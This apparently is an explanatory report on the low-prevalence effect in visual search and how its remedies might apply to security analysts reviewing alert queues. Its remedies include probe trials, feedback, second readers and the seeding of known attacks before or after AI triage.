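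| Share of resamples in which probes gave... | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| a higher hit rate than two readers | 90% | 90% |
| a higher false alarm rate | 86% | over 99.9% |
| a less strict criterion (lower c) | 92% | 92% |
| higher sensitivity (d′) | 76% | 46% |

The criterion probably fell in both experiments, even though participants knew that the probes were artificial. This suggests that an employer could tell staff about inserted targets without losing the effect. Sensitivity may have risen slightly with the letters, but it apparently did not rise with the discs, where false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

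In a queue with 990 benign alerts, a false alarm rate of 20% would mean about 200 needless escalations, compared with about 70 at a third of that rate. A team that thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm might accept the extra escalations, since that weighting justifies a lower criterion. For such a team, requiring the remedy to raise d′ is too strict a test. But if the team only wants a lower criterion, it should check whether there are easier ways to get one than inserting hundreds of attacks.

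Chen and Howe's result contradicts Becker and colleagues' less than it appears to. Becker and colleagues tested whether probes help at all by comparing them with no remedy and letting them add to the workload. Chen and Howe removed a second reader to make room for the probes. One person with probes seems to have found at least as many targets as two people without them, which implies that the probes helped.

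The workloads were also equal only in the number of images. With the letters, readers took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" with probes and 13.5 seconds in the two-reader arrangement. The discs showed no such difference. All the figures come from a handful of readers, so even the higher hit rates are uncertain.

### Far more targets than an airport would insert

Probes made up a sixth of the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and a quarter in the others. In Chen and Howe's study, they were about 40% of the images each reader saw. Airports insert threat images into the X-rays of only 1–4% of bags, so these experiments may overstate how much threat image projection can reduce misses.

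The opposite is also possible. Becker and colleagues started from a prevalence of 10% and at most tripled it for any one target. If real threats appear in one bag in 10,000, projecting threats into 1% of bags makes threats about a hundred times as common. That would be a much larger change on a logarithmic curve like the one Mitroff and Biggs fitted. No experiment here started from a prevalence that low.

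Becker and colleagues mention research by Catchpole and colleagues, which found that detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that did not. Becker and colleagues give no figures, and if the research measured detection of projected threats, practice with the images could explain much of the gain.

### Telling people that they miss more than they do

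If probes work by changing what people believe, changing the belief directly might be simpler. Schwark and colleagues did this in 2012 by falsely telling participants that they had missed a target after 20% of the displays without one. Both hits and false alarms rose. But participants also won and lost points for their answers, so the messages may not have been the only cause.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, removed the points. Sixty volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of them with a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. After each of the first four blocks, two groups received invented feedback. One group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, while the other read that they were missing about 16%. A third group received no feedback.

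People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those without feedback. They also took longer to clear an image and raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not detectably change. Praise made no detectable difference to detection, but praised people rated their own effort and motivation more highly than criticised people did. This is a reason not to judge such a remedy by how motivated staff say they feel.

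In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to avoid the extra false alarms by exaggerating these errors in the feedback too. Participants read that they were wrong on about 16% of healthy images, compared with 5% for most people. They raised more false alarms than people without feedback, and their misses no longer fell detectably. Perhaps the criticism only made them doubt their judgement. Each group had only 20 people, so a modest drop in misses could have gone undetected.

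Exaggerated feedback is a poor idea in a workplace, even apart from the false alarms. Employers use error rates to decide who needs retraining, so a false figure would be unfair to the analyst it describes. Analysts also talk to each other and may notice that they have all been told they are worse than average, which would give them reason to doubt genuine feedback too.

With inserted targets, managers don't need to give analysts false error rates, because they can truthfully tell an analyst, for example, that they missed three of the last ten targets. Inserted targets also involve some deception, since the analyst believes for a few minutes that a staged attack is real. But staff can agree to this in advance, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did, whereas false error rates work only if people don't know they are false.

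Kunar and colleagues also found a way to reduce misses without deceiving participants. In another experiment with mammograms, half of the participants read a factual account of breast screening. The others read a similar text that stressed the harm done by wrong diagnoses and asked them to search as well as they could. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The effect on misses was 0.87 standard deviations, about half the 1.63 produced by false criticism in the first experiment.

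This may not work on professionals, who already know that a missed cancer or a stolen database matters. Similarly, a signed promise to search carefully reduced misses when volunteers searched for a meaningless letter, but not when they searched mammograms. One explanation Kunar and colleagues consider is that people looking for cancer were already trying hard.

### Making people search longer or more thoroughly

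Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that the low-prevalence effect remained when people had to wait before answering. A delay should help if people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, but it can't make them use the extra time to search. It does prevent hasty key presses in simple searches.

Researchers have also used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues report that this neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the low-prevalence effect. The closest equivalent in a security tool would be a panel listing the logs an analyst has not opened. The failure in visual search is a reason to test such a panel before relying on it, though an unopened log is a more specific hint than an unviewed part of an image.

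Splitting a display into two halves and showing them one after the other did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Filming people while they searched improved their detection of common and rare targets alike, so they still missed rare targets more often.

### A second reader

The evidence on second readers is mixed, and researchers disagree about what Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007. Kunar and colleagues count it as a success for double reading, whereas Becker and colleagues count it as a failure. Chen and Howe add that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. However, a 2021 experiment by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found fewer misses when two people searched each mammogram.

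A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same targets, as with an AI filter and its auditor. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets were almost completely random, while more of the misses of faint targets were consistent. A second analyst should therefore help most with attacks that are obvious to anyone who opens the right log, and least with attacks that look harmless to everyone.

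Reviewers can also split the work by type of target. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for only one type. A security team could assign different types of attack to different analysts, but each analyst would then have to read the whole queue.

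### Paying more for rarer targets

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested the effect of reward in an online task where people searched for three targets, some rarer than others. When rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed them less often than when all targets earned the same. The low-prevalence effect shrank, but prevalence still influenced the search more than reward did.

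Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a larger reward could restore the detection of rare targets, but two later studies did not confirm this. A bonus for catching real attacks would also be awkward in a SOC, because an analyst might go a year without earning one. Inserted attacks would give every analyst regular chances to earn the bonus, as at airports that reward screeners for their scores. However, analysts would then have a strong incentive to learn to recognize the inserted attacks.

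### Asking which item looks most like a target

In 2022, Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it, however rare targets were. But they also had to pick an item from every display without a target, so an airport screener following the same instructions would have to flag an item in every bag.

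Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) tried to fix this by adding a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen as most similar really was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in that decision. Even after choosing the right item, people were too ready to say "no" when targets were rare, as a strict criterion predicts.

The first step is more practical in an alert queue than at a checkpoint. An analyst could pick the day's five most suspicious alerts and investigate them in depth without first deciding whether any of them is an attack. The analyst would still have to make a yes-or-no decision at the end of each investigation, but with better evidence, and rarity should affect that decision less when the evidence is strong.

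## How known attacks can be seeded into an alert queue

A seeded alert is a known attack, replayed or simulated, that a security team places in its own queue. The team knows the right answer, so it can calculate a hit rate, which it can't do with real attacks. Seeding might also reduce misses by making attacks less rare, as probe trials do in the laboratory. But nobody seems to have published a controlled trial comparing analysts with and without seeded alerts, so there is much better evidence that seeding measures how often analysts catch attacks than that it helps them catch more.

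*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for seeding attacks and provides free software for most of it. The principle comes from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that inserts artificial signals into its own detection system at random times. LIGO has much the same problem as a SOC, since it looks for rare and sometimes faint events without an independent record of when they happen.

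### Making a believable attack

A team can build a seed from a recording, from a staged attack or from an invented log entry.

| Source of the seed | What an analyst finds on investigating | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded attack traffic | Network alerts and connection logs | Login and antivirus records show nothing unless somebody adds matching entries |
| Authorised emulation, in which people imitate an attacker on the real network | Traces in every tool that the activity touches | It needs skilled people and can disrupt real systems |
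| Synthetic record, a log entry written to look like an attack | Only the entries that somebody wrote | The entries can easily contradict other records |

Rosso and colleagues use software that replays attacks from a library of network recordings. Each recording covers one phase of an attack, such as the initial scan or the contact with the attacker's server. A user arranges the recordings on a timeline, and the software rewrites the internet addresses so that the attack appears to target a machine on the monitored network. The software then plays the edited recordings to the network sensor, which raises alerts as it would for real traffic.

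Kersten and colleagues used this software to create the attack alerts for their study of ten junior analysts. They gave the victim machines unused addresses from the customer's own range, to avoid clashes with real activity, and replaced the name servers in the recordings with the customer's real ones. Using unused addresses is sensible in an experiment, but at work it could give the seed away, because an analyst who looked up the machine would find no owner and no history. A real machine's address would avoid this problem, but the machine's owner, if asked, would truthfully say that nothing had happened.

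Attacks that analysts can judge from records alone are easier to seed. If analysts would normally phone the employee whose account looks compromised, that employee has to be told about the test in advance.

The team also has to choose how hard the seeds should be. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, borrowed two measures from educational testing to assess the "impossible travel" alerts in their experiment. An alert's difficulty index is the share of people who judge it correctly, with about 85% as a target for yes-or-no questions. Its discrimination index compares strong and weak performers:

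discrimination = (correct answers in the top group − correct answers in the bottom group) / size of each group

The groups were the 27% of participants with the highest and lowest overall scores. A value above 0.4 means the alert separates good analysts from poor ones well. In one condition 24 of the 50 alerts reached this level, and in the other 27 did. The lowest value was −0.29, for an alert that weak performers judged correctly more often than strong ones. Each group had only seven people, so a difference of two people produced that value, and a team would need more data before dropping a seed on this basis.

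Alerts that nearly everyone judges correctly are useless for ranking analysts, but Roden and Layman think they help people learn what an attack looks like. Seeds with debatable answers are a bigger problem. Two of Roden and Layman's benign alerts involved nearly impossible travel, and participants probably escalated them to be safe. If experienced colleagues can't agree that an alert deserves escalation, an analyst who closes it hasn't clearly missed anything.

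### From insertion to clean-up

Analysts should not be able to predict when a seed will arrive, what kind of attack it contains or which machine it involves. Every batch of 20 alerts in the study by Kersten and colleagues contained exactly one injected attack. An analyst who noticed such a pattern at work could find the seed and then review the rest of the batch less carefully.

After the analyst decides, the team records the verdict and preferably the reasons. Rosso and colleagues' method counts a report as a hit if it names both the attacker's address and the victim's. An analyst can score a hit without understanding the attack. When students tested the method, only 10 of the 22 reports on one attack correctly identified how the attacker had got in. A seed that nobody opens should count as a miss after a set time.

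Someone has to tell the defenders that an attack was seeded before their response does any damage. In 2022 a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated attackers inside a large organisation, with the knowledge of only a few staff. CISA (2023) reports that one of the staged actions led the defenders to isolate a computer and send it for forensic examination. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes a later exercise in which defenders could have contained the intrusion only by shutting down a critical server, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline.

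The best time to reveal that an alert was seeded is after the analyst has committed to a verdict but before anyone disconnects a machine, locks an account or calls a customer. The team should also reveal missed seeds soon after the analyst closes them. Software that responds automatically to escalated alerts must ignore seeds. The test then covers only detection, but the team can practise its response openly on another day.

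Finally, the seeded attacks have to be removed from the records. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes one way to do this in Google's security platform. Each synthetic event carries a label, and by default the platform keeps the resulting detections out of cases, automated responses, risk scores and the dashboards that analysts use for triage.

Those defaults suit Google's purpose of testing detection rules, but a seed meant for analysts has to reach them with its label hidden. Searches on the platform also leave out synthetic events by default, so an analyst who investigated a seed would find none of the supporting records. If the team makes the events visible, it needs to keep analysts from seeing the labels or changing the setting, or they could look up which alerts are drills.

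Seeds should also be removed from the alert history. Analysts often check how earlier alerts of the same type turned out, and a history full of "test" entries would make the next real attack look like a test. If an AI triage system learns from analysts' verdicts, seeds should be correctly labeled or left out of its training data, especially those that analysts wrongly closed.

### Before or after AI triage

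A seed inserted before AI triage tests every stage from the sensor to the analyst. In the earlier example, the AI system escalates 90% of attacks, so it would close ten of 100 such seeds. If analysts find 84% of the 90 they receive, they find about 76. To learn which stage missed each of the other 24, the team must record what happened to every seed at each stage.

In the 2024 exercise, starting early exposed a fault that a seed placed directly in the queue would have missed. CISA staged the creation of new administrator accounts. The organisation had an alert for this, but somebody had disabled it. The exercise team and its contacts in the organisation discovered the problem, enabled the alert and repeated the action, and the alert then appeared on the monitoring screen.

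A seed inserted after AI triage tests only the human reviewer. It has to include whatever the AI system normally adds, such as a severity score or a summary of its investigation, because an alert without these additions would stand out. Running the attack through a copy of the AI system is probably the easiest way to produce them.

Seeds inserted before triage hardly test the person who audits closed alerts. The AI system closes a tenth of the seeds, and the audit sample contains a twentieth of the closed alerts, so only one seed in 200 reaches the auditor. For ten seeds a day to reach the auditor, 2,000 a day would have to be inserted before triage. Seeds meant to test the auditor therefore have to be added directly to the audit sample.

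### Seeds that resemble the AI system's mistakes

The real attacks in an audit sample are ones the AI system judged harmless. If the seeds are obvious attacks that the system would have escalated, the auditor may find every seed and still miss the real attacks. Obvious seeds could even do harm, since Becker and colleagues found that probes mainly help people find targets that resemble the probes.

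A team can collect suitable seeds by running many known attacks through a copy of the AI system and keeping those it closes. If the system wrongly closes 10% of attacks, collecting 20 seeds requires running about 200. At the 3.1% miss rate that Tsegai and colleagues reported for their AIDA system, it would require running about 650. The team should also add real attacks that the system closed and someone later found another way, though there may be few of these.

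Each seeded attack needs evidence that a person could find, ideally in a log that the AI system failed to search. Without such evidence, a miss doesn't measure the auditor's performance.

This method covers only attacks the team already knows about. The AI system's mistakes will also change when its developer updates it, so the team has to screen the seeds again after each update.

### Ten seeds a day in the audit sample

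The audit sample in the earlier example contains 489 alerts a day and a real attack about once every ten days. The table shows the effect of adding seeds.

| Seeds per day | Prevalence, counting seeds | Share of attacks that are seeds | Working days to collect 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 0.2% | 91% | 200 |
| 10 | 2% | 99% | 20 |
| 50 | 9% | 99.8% | 4 |

Seeding ten known attacks a day raises prevalence a hundredfold, but an auditor who finds an attack can then be 99% sure that it was seeded. Using fewer seeds barely reduces that certainty, because even one a day outnumbers real attacks by ten to one.

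Auditors might look as carefully as before but treat what they find with less urgency. Someone who has found 99 drills in a row may be slow to report the hundredth attack. This doubt won't delay the response much if the rule is to treat every attack as real until the coordinator says otherwise, and the coordinator replies within minutes of the report. The coordinator must also be reachable at night, when an unanswered question about whether something is a drill could delay the response by hours.

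The extra prevalence is less clearly good for detection. The earlier reviewer has a d′ of 2 and thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Without seeds, this reviewer's ideal c in the audit sample is about 1.9, which catches 17% of attacks. A reviewer who counts seeds as attacks should lower c to about −0.4. That raises the hit rate to 91%, but also raises false alarms from about one a day to about 128.

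The reviewer would find one more real attack about every two weeks, but would raise roughly 1,700 extra false alarms for each one. This is worse overall if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which is the weighting the reviewer uses. It is better only if a miss is more than about 1,700 times as bad, which is possible for a company that could lose its whole customer database. Real people probably adjust much less than the formula implies, so there should be fewer extra detections and fewer extra false alarms. The calculation also leaves out that reviewers could learn from the seeds where to look, which would improve their sensitivity.

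Seeding doesn't change how rare real attacks are, so a reviewer who cared only about real attacks would have no reason to adjust. Seeding can reduce misses only if reviewers also want to catch the seeds, or if their expectations shift whether or not they intend it, as seems to have happened to Chen and Howe's participants.

The escalated queue, by contrast, already contains about 18 real attacks among 218 alerts a day. If two seeds were added each day, only a tenth of the attacks would be drills, and prevalence would stay almost unchanged. Seeds there would measure analysts' performance but have little effect on their expectations or urgency.

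### How many seeds a team needs

Suppose an analyst finds 18 of 20 seeded attacks. The observed hit rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the analyst might be missing as few as 3% of such attacks or as many as 30%.

Comparing hit rates between two periods takes more seeds. A team needs about 200 seeds in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. At ten seeds a day, the team collects 200 in about a month. Detecting the same fall for each of five analysts who share the seeds equally would take 100 working days per period, and some analysts may leave in that time.

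A perfect score on 60 seeds also doesn't rule out a 5% miss rate, because a reviewer who misses 5% of attacks has about a one in 20 chance of catching all 60.

All these figures assume that each seed is a separate test. In practice a team will reuse attacks, and an analyst who misses one copy will probably miss others. A standard correction is

effective number of seeds = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

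where *n* is the number of seeds, *m* is the number made from each attack, and *r* is the correlation between verdicts on copies of the same attack. If a team makes 200 seeds from 20 attacks and *r* is 0.2, they are worth only about 71 independent ones. More variety is therefore better than more copies.

Even with a good estimate of the auditor's hit rate, it remains very uncertain how many attacks the AI system wrongly closes. Suppose the auditor reads 5% of closed alerts, finds 90% of the seeds in them, and finds one real attack in 30 days. Dividing that one attack by 0.05, by 0.9 and by 30 days gives an estimate of 0.7 wrongly closed attacks a day. Because the estimate rests on a single attack, its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 4. Seeds can show that an auditor who finds nothing is paying attention, but they can't make up for the small number of real attacks in the sample.

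### How seeding can go wrong

Analysts may learn to recognise the seeds, just as screeners could learn to spot the flawed images described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Signs of a seeded alert include a machine with no history or a repeated attacker address. A team can check for this by asking analysts whether they think an alert is a seed, after they give a verdict but before they are told.

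It is hard to notice when seeds cover too few types of attack, because the scores can be accurate and still misleading. A team that replays the same ten malware recordings will learn how well its analysts find those ten, but not necessarily how well they find other attacks.

Seeds also take up analysts' time. Kersten and colleagues planned for ten minutes per alert, and at that rate ten seeds a day would take 100 minutes. A convincing attack may take much longer, and if a senior analyst joins in before the reveal, the team loses that time too.

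The worst outcome of seeding would be an analyst recognising a real attack but ignoring it because it looks like a test. Seeding need not cause this if analysts have to report every attack before they learn whether it was a test. The risk arises when analysts can decide for themselves that an attack is a test, for example because somebody mentioned that one was due that week.

Managers may also use the scores to punish people. With 20 seeds each, about one in eight analysts with a true hit rate of 90% would find 16 or fewer by chance, so a manager who disciplined everyone who scored that low would regularly discipline good analysts. The easiest way for an analyst to avoid this is to escalate almost everything, so the team needs to track false alarms as well as hits. This is fairly simple in the audit sample, because nearly all the unseeded alerts are benign and the share of them that an auditor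 escalates is close to the false alarm rate.

### Whether staff would accept it

Radiologists have considered a similar scheme. In *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, Phelps, Callen and colleagues (2018) asked members of an association of academic radiologists about adding fictional patients to their normal work to monitor performance. Of the 153 who replied, 44% disagreed with the idea, 31% agreed and 25% were neutral. Only 4% strongly agreed, and 16% strongly disagreed.

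| Barrier to using fictional patients | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Time away from clinical work | 89% |
| Confusion when trying to report an abnormal result | 84% |
| Fear of liability in court | 72% |
| Fear of disciplinary action | 67% |
| Distraction from wondering which patients are real | 63% |
| Feeling upset or patronised | 58% |

Only a tenth of the 1,503 people who were sent the survey answered, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents had also probably never experienced what was being proposed. The 14 specialists in Evans and colleagues' study did agree to read planted mammograms, but they were volunteers in a temporary research project.

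Some of the radiologists' objections can be addressed in a SOC. Telling analysts promptly that an alert was seeded would prevent most of the confusion over reporting, because they would know before calling anyone outside the team. Liability is harder to deal with. A record showing that analysts miss a fifth of known attacks could be awkward for a company after a breach, and managers might prefer not to keep such a record.

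The respondents' other answers suggest that they objected less to feedback than to what others might do with it. Almost all (97%) thought the radiologist should receive the results, while 57% would also have sent them to a radiology supervisor and 6% to a supervisor outside radiology. For the best response to an error, 76% chose an immediate acknowledgement and 7% chose a lesson followed by a test. More than half wanted to learn the result immediately.

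This evidence suggests that a team would meet less resistance if each analyst saw their own results and managers saw only the team's. Showing managers only the team's score also makes sense because it becomes reliable long before an individual's does.

Most of the radiologists wanted fictional patients of typical difficulty (87%) or with life-threatening conditions (82%), but only 27% wanted ones with rare diseases. If analysts have similar preferences, a programme that lets them choose the seeded attacks may leave out the rare ones that they are most likely to miss.

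### What exercises in real organisations have found

Blind exercises are the closest common practice to seeding. In the 2022 exercise, CISA staged 13 actions meant to provoke a response from an organisation whose security it considered mature. The organisation reported no reaction to ten of them. Of the other three, one led to the computer being isolated, antivirus software removed a file in another, and four employees reported the third, a simulated ransomware attack.

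CISA attributes the lack of response mainly to insufficient monitoring, so in many cases there may have been no alert for anyone to read. The 77% is therefore not the analysts' miss rate. The later exercise, also with 13 staged actions, had a related weakness because nobody inside the organisation was assigned to observe the defenders' responses, and the exercise team could see only part of them.

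The defenders in that exercise did clearly fail once. A protection tool blocked the first malicious email attachment and raised an alert, but they neither read nor answered it. Lang, Berner and Langvik (2026) note in *You Had Us at the First Alert* that alerts raised during simulated attacks by the security consultancy TrustedSec also sometimes get no response. Neither source establishes why. The analysts may have expected another benign alert, had too many alerts to read, or not known who was supposed to respond.

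Some exercises also include training. CISA (2024) describes assessments in which the exercise team runs a long, unannounced simulation, then works openly with the defenders to improve detection. If detection improved afterwards, the training could explain it just as well as the simulated attack.

Companies also run frequent automated tests, but these usually bypass people. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022) describes an approach from the cyber defence team at Target, the retailer that attackers broke into in 2013. The system submits synthetic events on a schedule, and a test fails if the expected alert doesn't appear in time. A tag can send these alerts to a channel that analysts never see. Such a test would catch a broken detection rule, but not a failure like the one in 2013, when nobody acted on a working alert.

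### Experiments with injected attacks

Rosso and colleagues tested whether injecting attacks could reveal a small change in a SOC. In 63 small groups, 124 master's students worked for 50 minutes on a copy of a university SOC with recorded background traffic. Half of the groups used the default detection rules. The others had 14% of the active rules switched off, mainly rules about activities the university allowed, such as chat software. Every group faced the same two attacks, and switching off the rules did not affect the alerts from either attack.

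One attack set off several high-priority alerts. Of the groups with the default rules, 31% found it, compared with 39% of those with fewer rules, which was not a significant difference. The other attack set off only one high-priority alert, and the share of groups that found it rose from 28% with the default rules to 55% with fewer rules. The injected attacks therefore revealed an effect that would not have shown up in a count of closed tickets.

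The result also suggests that removing benign alerts helps people find a real one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because switching off the rules both raised the prevalence of attack alerts and reduced the workload. The students knew there would be at least one attack and earned bonus marks for finding one, so they had little reason to expect none. Groups with fewer rules also submitted slightly more reports about other activity, so a greater readiness to report may explain part of the difference.

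Kersten and colleagues' study of working analysts is closer to a trial, but both of its groups received the same injected attacks, so it can't show whether injecting attacks changes how analysts work.

Simulated phishing emails, which many companies send to their staff, are a more familiar kind of seed. Even if they worked well, they would be only indirect evidence that seeding helps alert reviewers, because the staff who receive them are trying to get through their email and aren't employed to look for attacks.

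A trial of seeding would need to measure detection in analysts who don't receive regular seeds. It could give some analysts several seeds a day for a few months and the others none, then insert the same test attacks into everyone's queue. The test attacks should differ from the earlier seeds, or the first group might do better by recognising them. With about 200 test verdicts in each group, and more if the attacks repeat, the trial could detect a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 90%.
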